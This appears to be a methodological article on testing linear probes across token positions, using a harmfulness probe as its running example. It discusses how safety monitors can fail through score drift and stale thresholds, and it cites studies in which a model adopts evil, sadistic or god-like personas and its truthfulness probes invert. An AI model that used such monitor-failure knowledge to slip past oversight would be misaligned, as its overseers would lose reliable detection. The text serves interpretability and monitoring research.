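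In step 7, each prompt has to keep the same shuffled label at every position. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) does something similar when comparing an activation probe with a behavioural baseline at nine points in 200 generated texts. It randomly swaps the two and applies each swap at all nine points, because the points share the same texts. With consistent labels, the control can also detect a faulty split, because a probe that has memorized test prompts will score above 0.5 even on shuffled labels.

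The same paper replaces each AUROC with the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A transfer matrix should not use this correction, because it would turn an inverted AUROC of 0.2 into an apparent success of 0.8. It also raises the chance level. With 124 examples of one class and 76 of the other, roughly the numbers in that paper, random scores would give an average corrected AUROC of about 0.53.

The intervals in step 8 show only the uncertainty from the test prompts. To include uncertainty from the training prompts, *Shifting Mechanisms* draws new sets of 1,000 training and 1,000 test prompts eight times, refits the probe each time and reports the spread. Cross-validation folds are a poorer substitute because their training sets overlap. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, any two of the eight folds share six of their seven training groups, so their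 results are correlated and the intervals are too narrow. For transfer, the most useful interval is for the difference between two cells. Both cells use the same prompts, so part of the error cancels.

### Choosing the layer

Every layer has its own transfer matrix, and choosing the layer with the best score inflates the result. Suppose a probe doesn't transfer at any of 32 layers, and the test set has 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The AUROC would vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the highest of 32 independent values would average 0.62. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the best cell within a matrix also inflates the result. If none of the probes transferred and the cells were independent, the highest of the 1,190 off-diagonal cells in a 35-by-35 matrix would average about 0.69.

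The simplest way to keep layer selection from biasing the score is to fix the layer in advance. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* uses layer 16, a middle layer chosen before any comparison. A later sweep found a stronger signal at layer 20, so the layer 16 scores probably understate the peak a little, but avoiding selection bias is worth that small loss.

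The alternative is to choose the layer on data that aren't used for the final score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors, tries every layer and picks the one with the highest average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. This is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so performance should be measured on fresh prompts.

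*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* selects the layer separately in each fold, using only the seven training groups, so the held-out data does not affect the choice. For its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, seven folds selected a layer between 17 and 19 and one selected layer 27. The paper then repeats the analysis with one fixed layer per model family. With fixed layers, moving the probe to a distilled model changed AUROC by between −0.013 and +0.011, compared with −0.011 to +0.010 when each fold selected its own layer, so the conclusion did not depend on how the layer was chosen.

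Choosing a layer is harder when testing transfer between positions, because the best layer at position 11 may not be the best at position 16. One fair rule is to take the layer with the highest native score on the training prompts, averaged over all positions. Choosing the layer by transfer score instead tests whether the probe transfers at any layer, and the result needs to be confirmed on a separate set of prompts. The exact layer may matter little within a range of layers. In Gilg and colleagues' preference experiments, a probe from any recorded layer from 26 onwards predicted well at any other recorded layer in that range.

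### How activations drift along a text

Even at a fixed layer, activations at different positions have different averages, sizes and patterns of variation. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate these influences by writing the activation for text c at position t as a sum:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

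Here μ is the overall mean, pos_t is the average vector at position t minus μ, ctx_c is the average vector for text c minus μ, and the last term is the remainder. The size of the positional part relative to the activations, after subtracting μ, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the texts. The average therefore changes with position in both models, but much more in GPT-2.

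Moving a probe from position A to position B adds w · (pos_B − pos_A) to every score, where w is the probe's direction and pos_A and pos_B are the positional parts of the activations. Song and Zhong found that the positional and textual parts were nearly orthogonal, at least in GPT-2, so the shift would be small if w lay in the textual directions. But pos_A is the same in every training example, so training at one position does not push w away from the positional directions. In a chat prompt, the different tokens at positions 11 and 16 add to the shift.

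Absolute position matters even in recent models, although most of them use rotary encodings, which represent only the distance between two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify two causes. First, attention weights must sum to one over all the tokens so far, and the number of those tokens grows along the text. Second, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on its own identity, and later positions attend heavily to it.

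The effect is strongest at the start of a text. Attention's dependence on absolute position fell by a factor of about four from the first five tokens to the next seven, then halved over the next thirteen. Places 11 and 16 of the running example are both in this early stretch, where drift is probably faster than in the middle of a long reply.

The scale of the activations also changes with position, most of all at the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first token's norm spikes 11-fold at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. Rescaling every token's vector before averaging reversed the sign of the paper's main measurement for that model. A transfer matrix should leave out the first token.

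The distance between the classes can also change between positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports this for short-term and long-term choices in a Qwen3 model. The vector that contrasts the two classes had a length of 30.30 at the last token of the user's text and 2.62 at the line break before the reply, which is about twelve times smaller. Probes trained at these two positions were 99.2% and about 93% accurate, respectively, so most of the information was still available at the line break.

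In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many directions the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B spread over at each position. They rescaled the vectors to unit length first, so the estimate is separate from any drift in scale. The number of directions rose steadily along the text, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. A context of 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next activation. The increase in directions means that more variation unrelated to harmfulness can fall along a transferred probe's direction w at later positions. The AUROC can then decline even if the class means stay equally far apart.

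### What a shift in the scores does to the threshold

Suppose an instruction probe's scores average −1 for harmless requests and +1 for harmful ones, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The means are four standard deviations apart, so d' is 4 and the AUROC is 0.998. A threshold of 0 puts 97.7% of each class's scores on the correct side.

At the new position, drift adds 2 to every score. The means are now +1 for harmless requests and +3 for harmful ones. Nearly all harmful requests still score above 0, but so do 97.7% of the harmless ones, which reduces accuracy on balanced data to 51%. The ranking has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.998.

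The usual fix is re-centring, which subtracts the average activation at the test position instead of the one at the training position. If half of the requests here are harmful, the average score at the new position is 2, and subtracting it restores the old means exactly.

With another mixture it goes wrong, and replies of different lengths can produce one. If refusals are short, most harmful requests drop out of the data before, say, response token 150. Suppose only 10% of the remaining examples are harmful. Their average score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and subtracting it puts the class means at −0.2 and +1.8. The threshold now cuts through the harmless class:

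| Position and centring | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Mean accuracy of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training position | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| New position, old centring | 0.998 | 100% | 97.7% | 51.1% |
| New position, re-centred, 50% harmful | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| New position, re-centred, 10% harmful | 0.998 | 100% | 34.5% | 82.8% |

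Re-centring therefore assumes that the mixture of classes is the same as in training, or at least known. A researcher who has labels at the test position can instead subtract the midpoint of the two class means, which doesn't depend on the mixture. But this effectively fits a new threshold with labelled data, so the probe is no longer fully frozen. In either case, the averages should come from the training prompts.

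Re-centring subtracts the same number, w · m, from every score at that position, so the AUROC column doesn't change. The centring therefore can't explain a low AUROC. Rescaling can change the AUROC, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation at the test position changes how much each coordinate contributes to the score, and so changes the probe's direction.

A probe on two coordinates shows how large the effect can be. At the training position, each coordinate separates the class means by 2, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The probe weights the coordinates equally and has an AUROC of 0.98. At the test position, the standard deviation of the noise in the second coordinate rises to 10 and nothing else changes. The frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.61. If the researcher standardizes both coordinates again at the test position, the same weights give an AUROC of 0.82.

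If the probe keeps the training position's normalization, a high score means that it can be used unchanged at the test position. Recomputing the means and standard deviations at the test position instead tests whether the same weights work once each position is normalized separately. Fixed normalization is the better default, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses it when moving probes between models. Reporting both scores shows how much of any drop in score comes from changes in the means and standard deviations.

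Drift does lower the AUROC if the researcher mixes positions in one calculation. Suppose half of the test activations in the example come from the training position and half from the new one. Harmful requests at the training position and harmless requests at the new position both have an average score of +1, so the probe ranks such pairs at random. The overall AUROC is about 0.87, although it is 0.998 at each position. For response tokens, the researcher should therefore compute the AUROC separately at each position, then average the results if a single number is needed.

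### The Sudoku transformer

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, encountered this problem in a small eight-layer transformer they trained on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each puzzle is a sequence of tokens. The clue digits come first, then a token that marks their end, then the solution move by move, including wrong guesses that the solver takes back.

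The researchers fitted 243 probes at the end-of-clues token, one for each combination of a digit and a row, column or box (9 × 27). Each probe predicts whether the digit is already present in that part of the grid. They trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280. In the middle layers, the probes reached perfect exact-match accuracy, meaning that all 27 answers for a given digit were correct.

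Then they applied the frozen probes at later tokens in the solution. Exact-match accuracy fell steadily toward zero as the grid filled up, but the AUROC of the same probes stayed at about 1.0 in layers 4 to 7 throughout the sequence and dipped only to about 0.98 in layer 8. The original directions therefore still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly, although accuracy alone would suggest that the representation vanished during the solution.

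Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the fall to the threshold. The probes learned it on a much emptier grid, and it is no longer the best one near the end, when almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box. If the entries are correct, the share of "present" answers equals the share of filled cells, because each empty cell leaves its digit missing from one row, one column and one box. That share is 31% in a puzzle with 25 clues and 94% when five cells remain empty.

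The scores within each class must have moved, as in the numerical example, because the mixture alone can't explain the collapse. If the scores had stayed where they were, a threshold that separated the classes perfectly at the start would have kept separating them with any mixture. The squared error of the predicted probabilities supports this. In layer 8 it approached its maximum of 1.0 at the end of the solution, so the probes there were almost certain of the wrong answer. Re-centring on the plain average would also be unsafe here, because the mixture changes at every step.

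Exact match makes the decline look steeper. If each of 27 independent answers is correct 90% of the time, all 27 are correct only 6% of the time. Reporting accuracy per answer alongside exact match would show how much of the decline comes from the scoring rule.

The experiment clearly establishes the threshold effect, but in an unusual setting. The network is small and has learned a single puzzle. The property also changes during the sequence, unlike harmfulness in the running example, which is fixed for each request. The probes therefore have to follow the current grid, not the one at the end of the clues.

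Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, so if the AUROC falls, either the signal weakened or its direction changed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies whether models distinguish valid from specious research methods in the sources they are given. With the same difference-of-means probe, the AUROC fell from 0.83 at an earlier position to 0.64 at the first token after the written reasoning in a Qwen model, and from 0.92 to 0.71 in an OLMo model.

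### Which scores to report

AUROC measures how well the direction separates harmful from harmless requests, but a monitor also needs a threshold. In the numerical example, a monitor with the old threshold would flag nearly every harmless request at the new position. If the drift had gone the other way, it would have missed 97.7% of the harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.998 in both cases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found a similar failure between two sets of prompts, where a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one set caught only 19% to 34% in the other, depending on the model.

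A probe with a high AUROC can also detect poorly when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with a newly fitted threshold. A study with a practical aim should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates at the frozen threshold alongside the AUROC. That threshold should come from examples outside the probe's training data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* sets it on the scores of the held-out folds.

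The report should include the full matrix, even the cells that failed, as well as the rule for choosing the layer, the normalization and the number of examples of each class at each position. It should list each transfer score beside the native score for the same test position.

Losses are hard to compare when native scores are close to 1. A drop from 0.999 to 0.990 is a larger loss in d' (1.1) than a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 (0.6). Laubrock therefore reports transfer between a base model and its post-trained version as a deficit in d', separately by position and depth. For texts whose authorship the models had to judge, the average deficit was at most 0.15 at the text's tokens, but it reached 0.7 to 1.9 at the last prompt position in the upper third of the network.

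Another useful measure is the fraction of d' that the probe keeps. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the transferred probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.897 on the distilled model, where a newly trained probe scored 0.930, and kept 88% of d'. The paper also shows that if both classes form round clouds of equal size and the only change is that the class direction turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of d'.

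Under this formula, when native scores are at the ceiling, equal AUROCs don't establish that the direction is the same at both positions. This limit also applies to perfect scores in the Sudoku experiment. If the native d' is 8 and the direction turns by 50 degrees, the old probe still has a d' of 5.1 and an AUROC of 0.9999, which would appear as 1.0 on any plot. Harder test examples, with native scores around 0.9, leave room for a difference to appear.

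## What successful, failed and inverted transfer say about copying

A frozen probe tested at a new position may still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, rank them no better than chance, or rank them in reverse. Under simple assumptions, the outcome depends on the angle between the direction that separates the classes at the first position and the direction that separates them at the second. Several different processes can produce the same angle, so the angle alone doesn't show how the two representations came to be related.

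### The cosine model of transfer

Let A be the last instruction token and B the last template token, at the same layer. At A, the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one is a vector of length m_A in the direction of the unit vector u. At B, this difference has length m_B and the direction of the unit vector v. At each position, individual activations scatter around these averages with the same standard deviation in every direction, σ_A at A and σ_B at B.

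When the noise is equal in all directions, the best linear probe at A has its weight vector along u. At B, this probe projects the activations onto u, so the mean scores of the two classes differ by u · (m_B v) = m_B cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. The scores within each class have a standard deviation of σ_B, because the noise is as large along u as along any other direction. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the same cosine rule as for probes moved between models:

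$$d'_{A \to B} = \frac{m_B \cos\theta}{\sigma_B} = d'_B \cos\theta$$

where d'_B is the native d' at B. The strength of the signal at A drops out. It matters only for how accurately the researcher can estimate u. With a native d' of 3 at B, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between u and v | Cosine | d' of the transferred probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.60 | 0.97 |
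| 60° | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −1.50 | 0.14 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −3.00 | 0.02 |

A probe can therefore transfer well even when the angle between the directions at the two positions is fairly large. In the invented transfer matrix of the running example, the instruction probe scored 0.90 at the last template token, where the native score was 0.97. These scores correspond to d' values of 1.81 and 2.66, so the cosine is 0.68 and the angle is about 47 degrees. In the response, the probe scored 0.58 and the native score was 0.93, which implies a cosine of 0.14 and an angle of 82 degrees. The cosine is the same whichever of the two positions the probe was trained on, so transfer that works only one way requires unequal noise or some other departure from the model's assumptions.

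A score between success and failure can mean that the whole code has turned by 60 degrees or, equivalently, that the old direction remains at half strength beside a new, perpendicular one. Laubrock found intermediate scores when he moved authorship probes between a base model and its post-trained version at the last prompt position. In the upper third of the network, the average d' was as high as 2.0, but it was near zero for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts. He concluded that post-training had reorganized the code at this position rather than replaced it.

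In the formula, a failed transfer means that either cos θ or the native d' is near zero. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a failure on changed text. Its probes decode information about a disturbance that the researchers injected into an earlier part of the input. In networks with random weights, the frozen probes were 20.6% to 28.9% accurate on new text with numbered sentences, but 11.1% to 12.2% accurate on the same text without the numbers. Deleting the numbers also shifted every later token and shortened the distance to the probed position. The paper warns against concluding that the activations no longer contained the information. Comparing activations with and without the injection gave separate evidence that the disturbance reaches later tokens.

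### The cosine expected by chance

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If u is the first coordinate axis and v is a random unit vector in n dimensions, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's n coordinates sum to one and have the same average, so each averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√n. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

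If the native d' is 3, a cosine of 0.016 gives the transferred probe a d' of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.51. Unrelated directions therefore make transfer fail rather than invert. A cosine of −0.5 would be 32 standard deviations below zero, so a clear inversion needs a different explanation.

In practice, 0.016 is a lower limit, because a trained model's activations vary mostly within a much smaller set of directions. If u and v both lay in the same 50-dimensional subspace, the typical chance cosine would be 0.14. A researcher can get a more realistic baseline by repeatedly shuffling the labels independently at the two positions, refitting both probes and measuring the cosine between them.

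The cosine between two trained weight vectors also differs somewhat from the cosine in the formula. The preference probes that Gilg and colleagues fitted in later layers worked well at one another's layers, although some pairs had a cosine of only about 0.5, for which the formula would predict a large loss. Weights can differ a lot along directions in which the activations barely vary, with little effect on the scores. Limited training data also adds random differences. The baseline for the cosine between probes at A and B should therefore be the cosine between two probes from the same position, each fitted on half of the prompts.

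### Why the angle does not reveal the route

Suppose a single attention head copies harmfulness from A to B. The head's matrix W_OV alone then determines the angle at which the difference between harmful and harmless requests arrives at B, because the attention weight only scales the vector.

If u is an eigenvector of W_OV with a positive eigenvalue, the difference arrives along u and the old probe works. The forum post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* uses this principle to search for copying heads, computing the eigenvalues of each head's matrix in a small transformer. A negative eigenvalue reverses the vector, so the probe would rank the requests backwards even though the head carried the information without loss. Something similar exists in real models. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of notes on transformers, mentions the "copy suppression"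 head that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described in 2023, whose output makes the model less likely to repeat a token. That head acts on predicted words rather than on a property such as harmfulness, but the arithmetic would be the same.

Most directions are not eigenvectors of W_OV, so the difference usually arrives at an angle somewhere between aligned with u and reversed. If W_OV were a random matrix, the difference would typically arrive almost perpendicular to u. The vector at B also sums the outputs of many heads over many layers, and feed-forward blocks can change the result.

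A probe trained at position A can transfer perfectly to position B even if nothing passes from A to B, provided the model recomputes harmfulness at B from the same words and in the same way as at A.

A trained model might keep the same direction across positions because its weights are the same at every position. A later component that responds to u at one position will respond to u at every other, so one component can work throughout the text. But the direction might also change, because a response token may have to represent both whether the request was harmful and whether the reply so far is harmful, and using one direction for both would mix them up.

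Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, work with a formal model of representations that keep such things apart. It represents a piece of content (the filler) as a vector f and its place in a structure (the role) as a vector r, binds them by the product f ⊗ r, and adds up the products. If f is the difference between harmful and harmless, and the roles "request" and "reply" have unit vectors r₁ and r₂, the cosine between the two codes is

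$$\frac{(f \otimes r_1)\cdot(f \otimes r_2)}{\lVert f \rVert^2} = r_1 \cdot r_2$$

If two roles are perpendicular, their cosine is zero, so a probe for one role misses the same content in the other. Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. When they replaced the networks' internal states with the fitted approximation, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. In three language models, the structure explained over 60% of the variance at the full stop after sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They studied several roles within one vector, so applying the structure to different token positions is an extrapolation.

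The table lists what each history predicts for the probes, with re-encoding under both routes.

| Route to B | Direction at B | Native score at B | Transfer from A to B | First layer where B holds the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from A | same as at A | high | high | later than at A |
| Copied from A | different (re-encoded) | high | partial or at chance | later than at A |
| Copied from A | reversed (re-encoded) | high | below 0.5 | later than at A |
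| Recomputed at B | same as at A | high | high | any |
| Recomputed at B | different (re-encoded) | high | partial or at chance | any |
| Recomputed at B | reversed (re-encoded) | high | below 0.5 | any |
| Neither, B lacks the property | none | at chance | at chance | none |

Copying and recomputation predict the same scores for every direction. Only the order in which harmfulness becomes decodable at the two positions can distinguish them, and only if B comes first. For example, if harmfulness is decodable at B from layer 9 but at A only from layer 13, B did not get it from A, assuming the probes at A did not miss a weak early signal. If it is decodable at A first, B could have either copied or recomputed it.

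The scores of individual prompts provide a little more evidence. Suppose the native probe at A gives one harmful request an unusually low score. If the model copied the result from A to B, the native probe at B should also give that request a low score, even if the direction has changed. A researcher can test this by correlating the two native scores across prompts within each class. A correlation near zero would count against copying, unless noise at B hides the signal. A high correlation doesn't establish copying, because the same weights applied to the same words would produce the same error at both positions without it.

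A researcher can also look for a rotation directly by fitting a linear map from activations at B to activations at A on the same prompts, without using the labels, and then applying A's probe to the mapped vectors. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) shows how much such a map can uncover between the embeddings of corresponding tokens in two separately tokenized copies of English. In a 360-million-parameter model, the average cosine between matching tokens was 0.012 before mapping and 0.560 after a single linear map, with the second figure measured on tokens not used for fitting. For token positions, a successful map would mean that the probe failed because the direction changed, not because B lacks the information. It would not show that the information came from A, since two separate computations from the same words can also be related by a linear map.

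### How long a direction persists

In synthetic data, researchers know every hidden variable and the stretch of text it governs. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on 32-token sequences generated by a tree of hidden variables. Each pair of tokens has a parent variable, each pair of parents has a grandparent, and so on up to a single root. Cagnetta and Acevedo then used regression to find which variables each activation encodes.

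In layer 1, the second position encodes the parent of the first two tokens, and from layer 2 on, the third position encodes the same parent. Copying from the second position would produce this order, but a regression cannot confirm that attention copied the information.

Cagnetta and Acevedo also measured the average dot product between activations at two positions. A variable contributes to this average when both positions encode the variable along similar directions. In layer 4, they compared the second-to-last token with earlier ones and followed three hidden variables that govern spans of two, four and eight tokens. Each variable's contribution vanished at the end of its span. Variables that keep their direction across positions accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured values.

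Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many directions, called features, that are each active on few tokens. In all five language models tested on natural language, these features stayed active over longer runs of tokens in deeper layers, though the runs stopped lengthening or became slightly shorter in the last quarter of the network. If the same holds for probes, a probe for a property of the whole request should transfer further than a probe for the current phrase, and probes should transfer better in deeper layers than in early ones.

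The dot product misses any variable that the model keeps but writes in a new direction. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a model need not use the same direction at different positions, and they propose measuring the full covariance between positions to find how much of what persists changes direction.

### Testing a response probe on the prompt

You can also train a probe on the response and test it on the prompt. Information can't travel in that direction, because the model computes the vector at position 16 in the prompt before it writes any of the reply, and the reply doesn't change that vector.

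In the invented matrix, the response probe scored 0.83 at the last template token, place 16. One explanation is that the state there already determines, or makes likely, what the model will do, and the probe detects this. The other is that place 16 and the response tokens both reflect the harmfulness of the request, perhaps because the model copied that information forward from place 16. The probe would then work at both positions without detecting anything about the coming reply.

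Sampling also limits what a probe can anticipate. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request in 60 of 100 attempts. All 100 attempts have the same vector at position 16, so the probe gives them the same score and can't separate the refusals from the other replies. At best, the score reflects the probability of a refusal, and any AUROC above 0.5 comes from differences between prompts.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions learned from responses. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe how to build one for a trait such as sycophancy. The researcher instructs the model to show the trait in one set of responses and to avoid it in another. The vector is the difference between the two averages,

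$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

where D⁺ and D⁻ are the two sets and h(x) is the mean activation over all tokens of response x.

Projecting the last prompt token onto this vector is a response-to-prompt transfer, and instructions can affect both positions. The vector is built from two sets of responses that follow opposite instructions, so it may partly encode the instruction itself. If the test prompts also contain such instructions, a high projection could mean that the model is about to flatter the user or only that the prompt asks it to. Test prompts without any instruction about the trait avoid this problem.

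The method also needs a model that will produce both kinds of response. Zeng and colleagues could not build a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the examples, so they had to use one from a fine-tuned variant.

Researchers looking for anticipation more often train probes on prompt activations and label them by the response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, with four chat models and their four base versions. They trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict six attributes of the coming response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would feature, the option the model would choose after an explanation, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts. Predictions of length and number of reasoning steps correlated with the true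 values, more strongly in the chat models, and predictions of the other four attributes beat the random baseline. Probes trained on one dataset kept some of their accuracy on another dataset for the same task.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses linear classifiers on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last prompt token, to predict which multiple-choice option the model will choose after reasoning in writing. In one example, about bone cells, the reply opens with "Osteoclasts", which fits either option, and only the later word "reabsorption" shows which one the model chose. Even if such a probe succeeds, the question could be a common cause of both the probe's prediction and the model's choice, because it contains information about which option is right, and models usually choose the right one.

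Dong and colleagues mention two mechanisms from earlier work that correspond to this distinction. In "pre-caching", a model computes something at an early position because later positions will use it. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later. A probe on the prompt can succeed under either mechanism.

They also applied the trained probes at evenly spaced points along the response. For the choice of animal, they used only points before the first word that revealed it. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this to mean that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally has enough context to make the outcome apparent.

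The dip could also arise because these probes were trained on prompt activations. If the native d' stayed at 2 throughout the response, but the direction turned by 60 degrees in the middle and then turned back, the d' of a frozen linear probe would drop to 1 and then recover. The formula is not exact for nonlinear probes, but the same ambiguity applies to them. Training probes at the middle positions would show whether the plan really is harder to decode there.

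### Inverted transfer

A score below 0.5 can come from how the experiment is set up rather than from a reversed representation. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, the probe that scored 0.283 on new role pairs at the end of the sentence used the full activation. The paper also separately tested a small part of the activation associated with words the model might say, which scored 0.320 in all three models, and the rest of the activation, which scored 0.281. An inversion that appears in every part and every model probably comes from the setup, as the paper also concludes.

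The most thorough study of a real inversion is *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Each question appeared once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the model's reply, with nothing else in the context. They trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer token to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They then put the same kind of question and answer at the end of a conversation and applied the probe to the answer token there, without retraining it.

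Their measure is the margin

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other one. A negative margin means that non-factual answers score higher overall. Because the measure subtracts two scores from the same place in the conversation, any drift that affects both answers equally cancels out. A shifted threshold therefore can't explain a negative margin.

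A short prompt reversed the first version of the probe. The prompt announced that today was "opposite day" and then gave two example questions with false answers. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical versus unethical answers reversed in the same way. The researchers suspected that the probes had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which matches the truth in an empty context. For the remaining experiments, they therefore trained the factuality probe on questions from both the empty context and opposite day, so that its direction would work in both.

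The new probe still inverted in longer conversations, including one where the model discusses its own consciousness and another where it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After both, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic ("Do you experience qualia?") but was roughly unchanged for generic questions. Both kinds of question came equally late in the text, so a late position alone can't be the cause.

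The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these same conversations, which favours a stable margin for those questions and slightly weakens this comparison. But the order of the results was the same at every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the network.

The inversion also followed the role that the model was playing:

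- When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After the chakras conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the margin partly back, though not above zero.
- After a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin hardly changed.
- Conversations that Gemma had not written had about the same effect as one that it had.

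Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern more weakly, and Gemma 3 4B barely showed it. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the subtler questions too poorly to be used in the other tests.

One explanation is that the representation changed. The direction still stands for "factual", but after the chakras conversation the model represents false claims about chakras as factual. Another is that the probe always tracked something like "the answer that fits the current speaker" rather than factuality, and the two coincide in an empty context. Training the probe on opposite day rules out one version of this second explanation, in which answers simply reverse on instruction. It doesn't rule out the role-play version, because a model playing a god gives ordinary answers about sound and unusual ones about chakras instead of reversing every answer.

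The model's own answers favour the second reading. These are the percentages that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

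The margin became negative on the topics where the model had begun to answer wrongly, and stayed positive on general facts, where its answers remained correct. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation over a lasting change in the model's beliefs. Training a new probe would help to decide between these explanations. If it could separate true from false answers about chakras late in the conversation, along a direction that also worked for general facts, the model would still be representing the truth, and the old probe would have been tracking something else.

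Whether such a result counts as an inversion depends on the labels. Gilg and colleagues found a similar reversal with their preference probe, trained on Gemma-3-27B in its default role as a helpful assistant. They gave the model 500 harmful tasks and 500 benign counterparts, each with a response that carried out the task, and applied the probe in the response. By default, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones. Under a prompt that gave the model an evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. A baseline probe on a separate text-embedding model's output for the same conversations did not reverse (−3.23 by default and −1.01 under the evil persona), so the wording of the persona prompt is unlikely to explain the change.

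This probe inverts when scored against "harmless" but transfers when scored against what the evil persona prefers. Its predictions correlated at 0.24 with that persona's measured choices, although those choices correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues therefore conclude that the personas share part of a direction for preference. This supports the idea that a direction can keep its meaning while the model's evaluation changes.

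However, a reversal in behaviour doesn't always reverse the probe's predictions. Fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic character also largely reversed its preferences, but the default probe's predictions correlated with them at only −0.10. A probe fitted to the sadistic character reached 0.71, so the preferences were still decodable, mostly along other directions.

Copying could contribute to the inversion in conversations. When the model answers a question about chakras, the text contains its own earlier claims about them, which attention can carry to the answer token, but nothing about sound in a vacuum. The story about the sun is evidence against copying as the full explanation, because its false claims were equally available to attention and the margin barely moved. Lampinen and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. They did find that adding a direction to the activations just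 before the answer made "Yes" more likely in an empty context but less likely after the chakras conversation. However, this direction came from a different token than the factuality probe, so the experiment doesn't show what the probe's own direction does.

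## How to interpret asymmetric transfer

Suppose a harmfulness probe trained at the last instruction token of the prompt has an AUROC of 0.955 when tested in the response, while a probe trained in the response reaches only 0.756 on the prompt. One possible explanation is that the model copies its representation of harmfulness forward into the response and adds something to it. The prompt probe would work in the response because the original part is still there. The response probe would do worse on the prompt because it also learned to use the added part, which is missing there.

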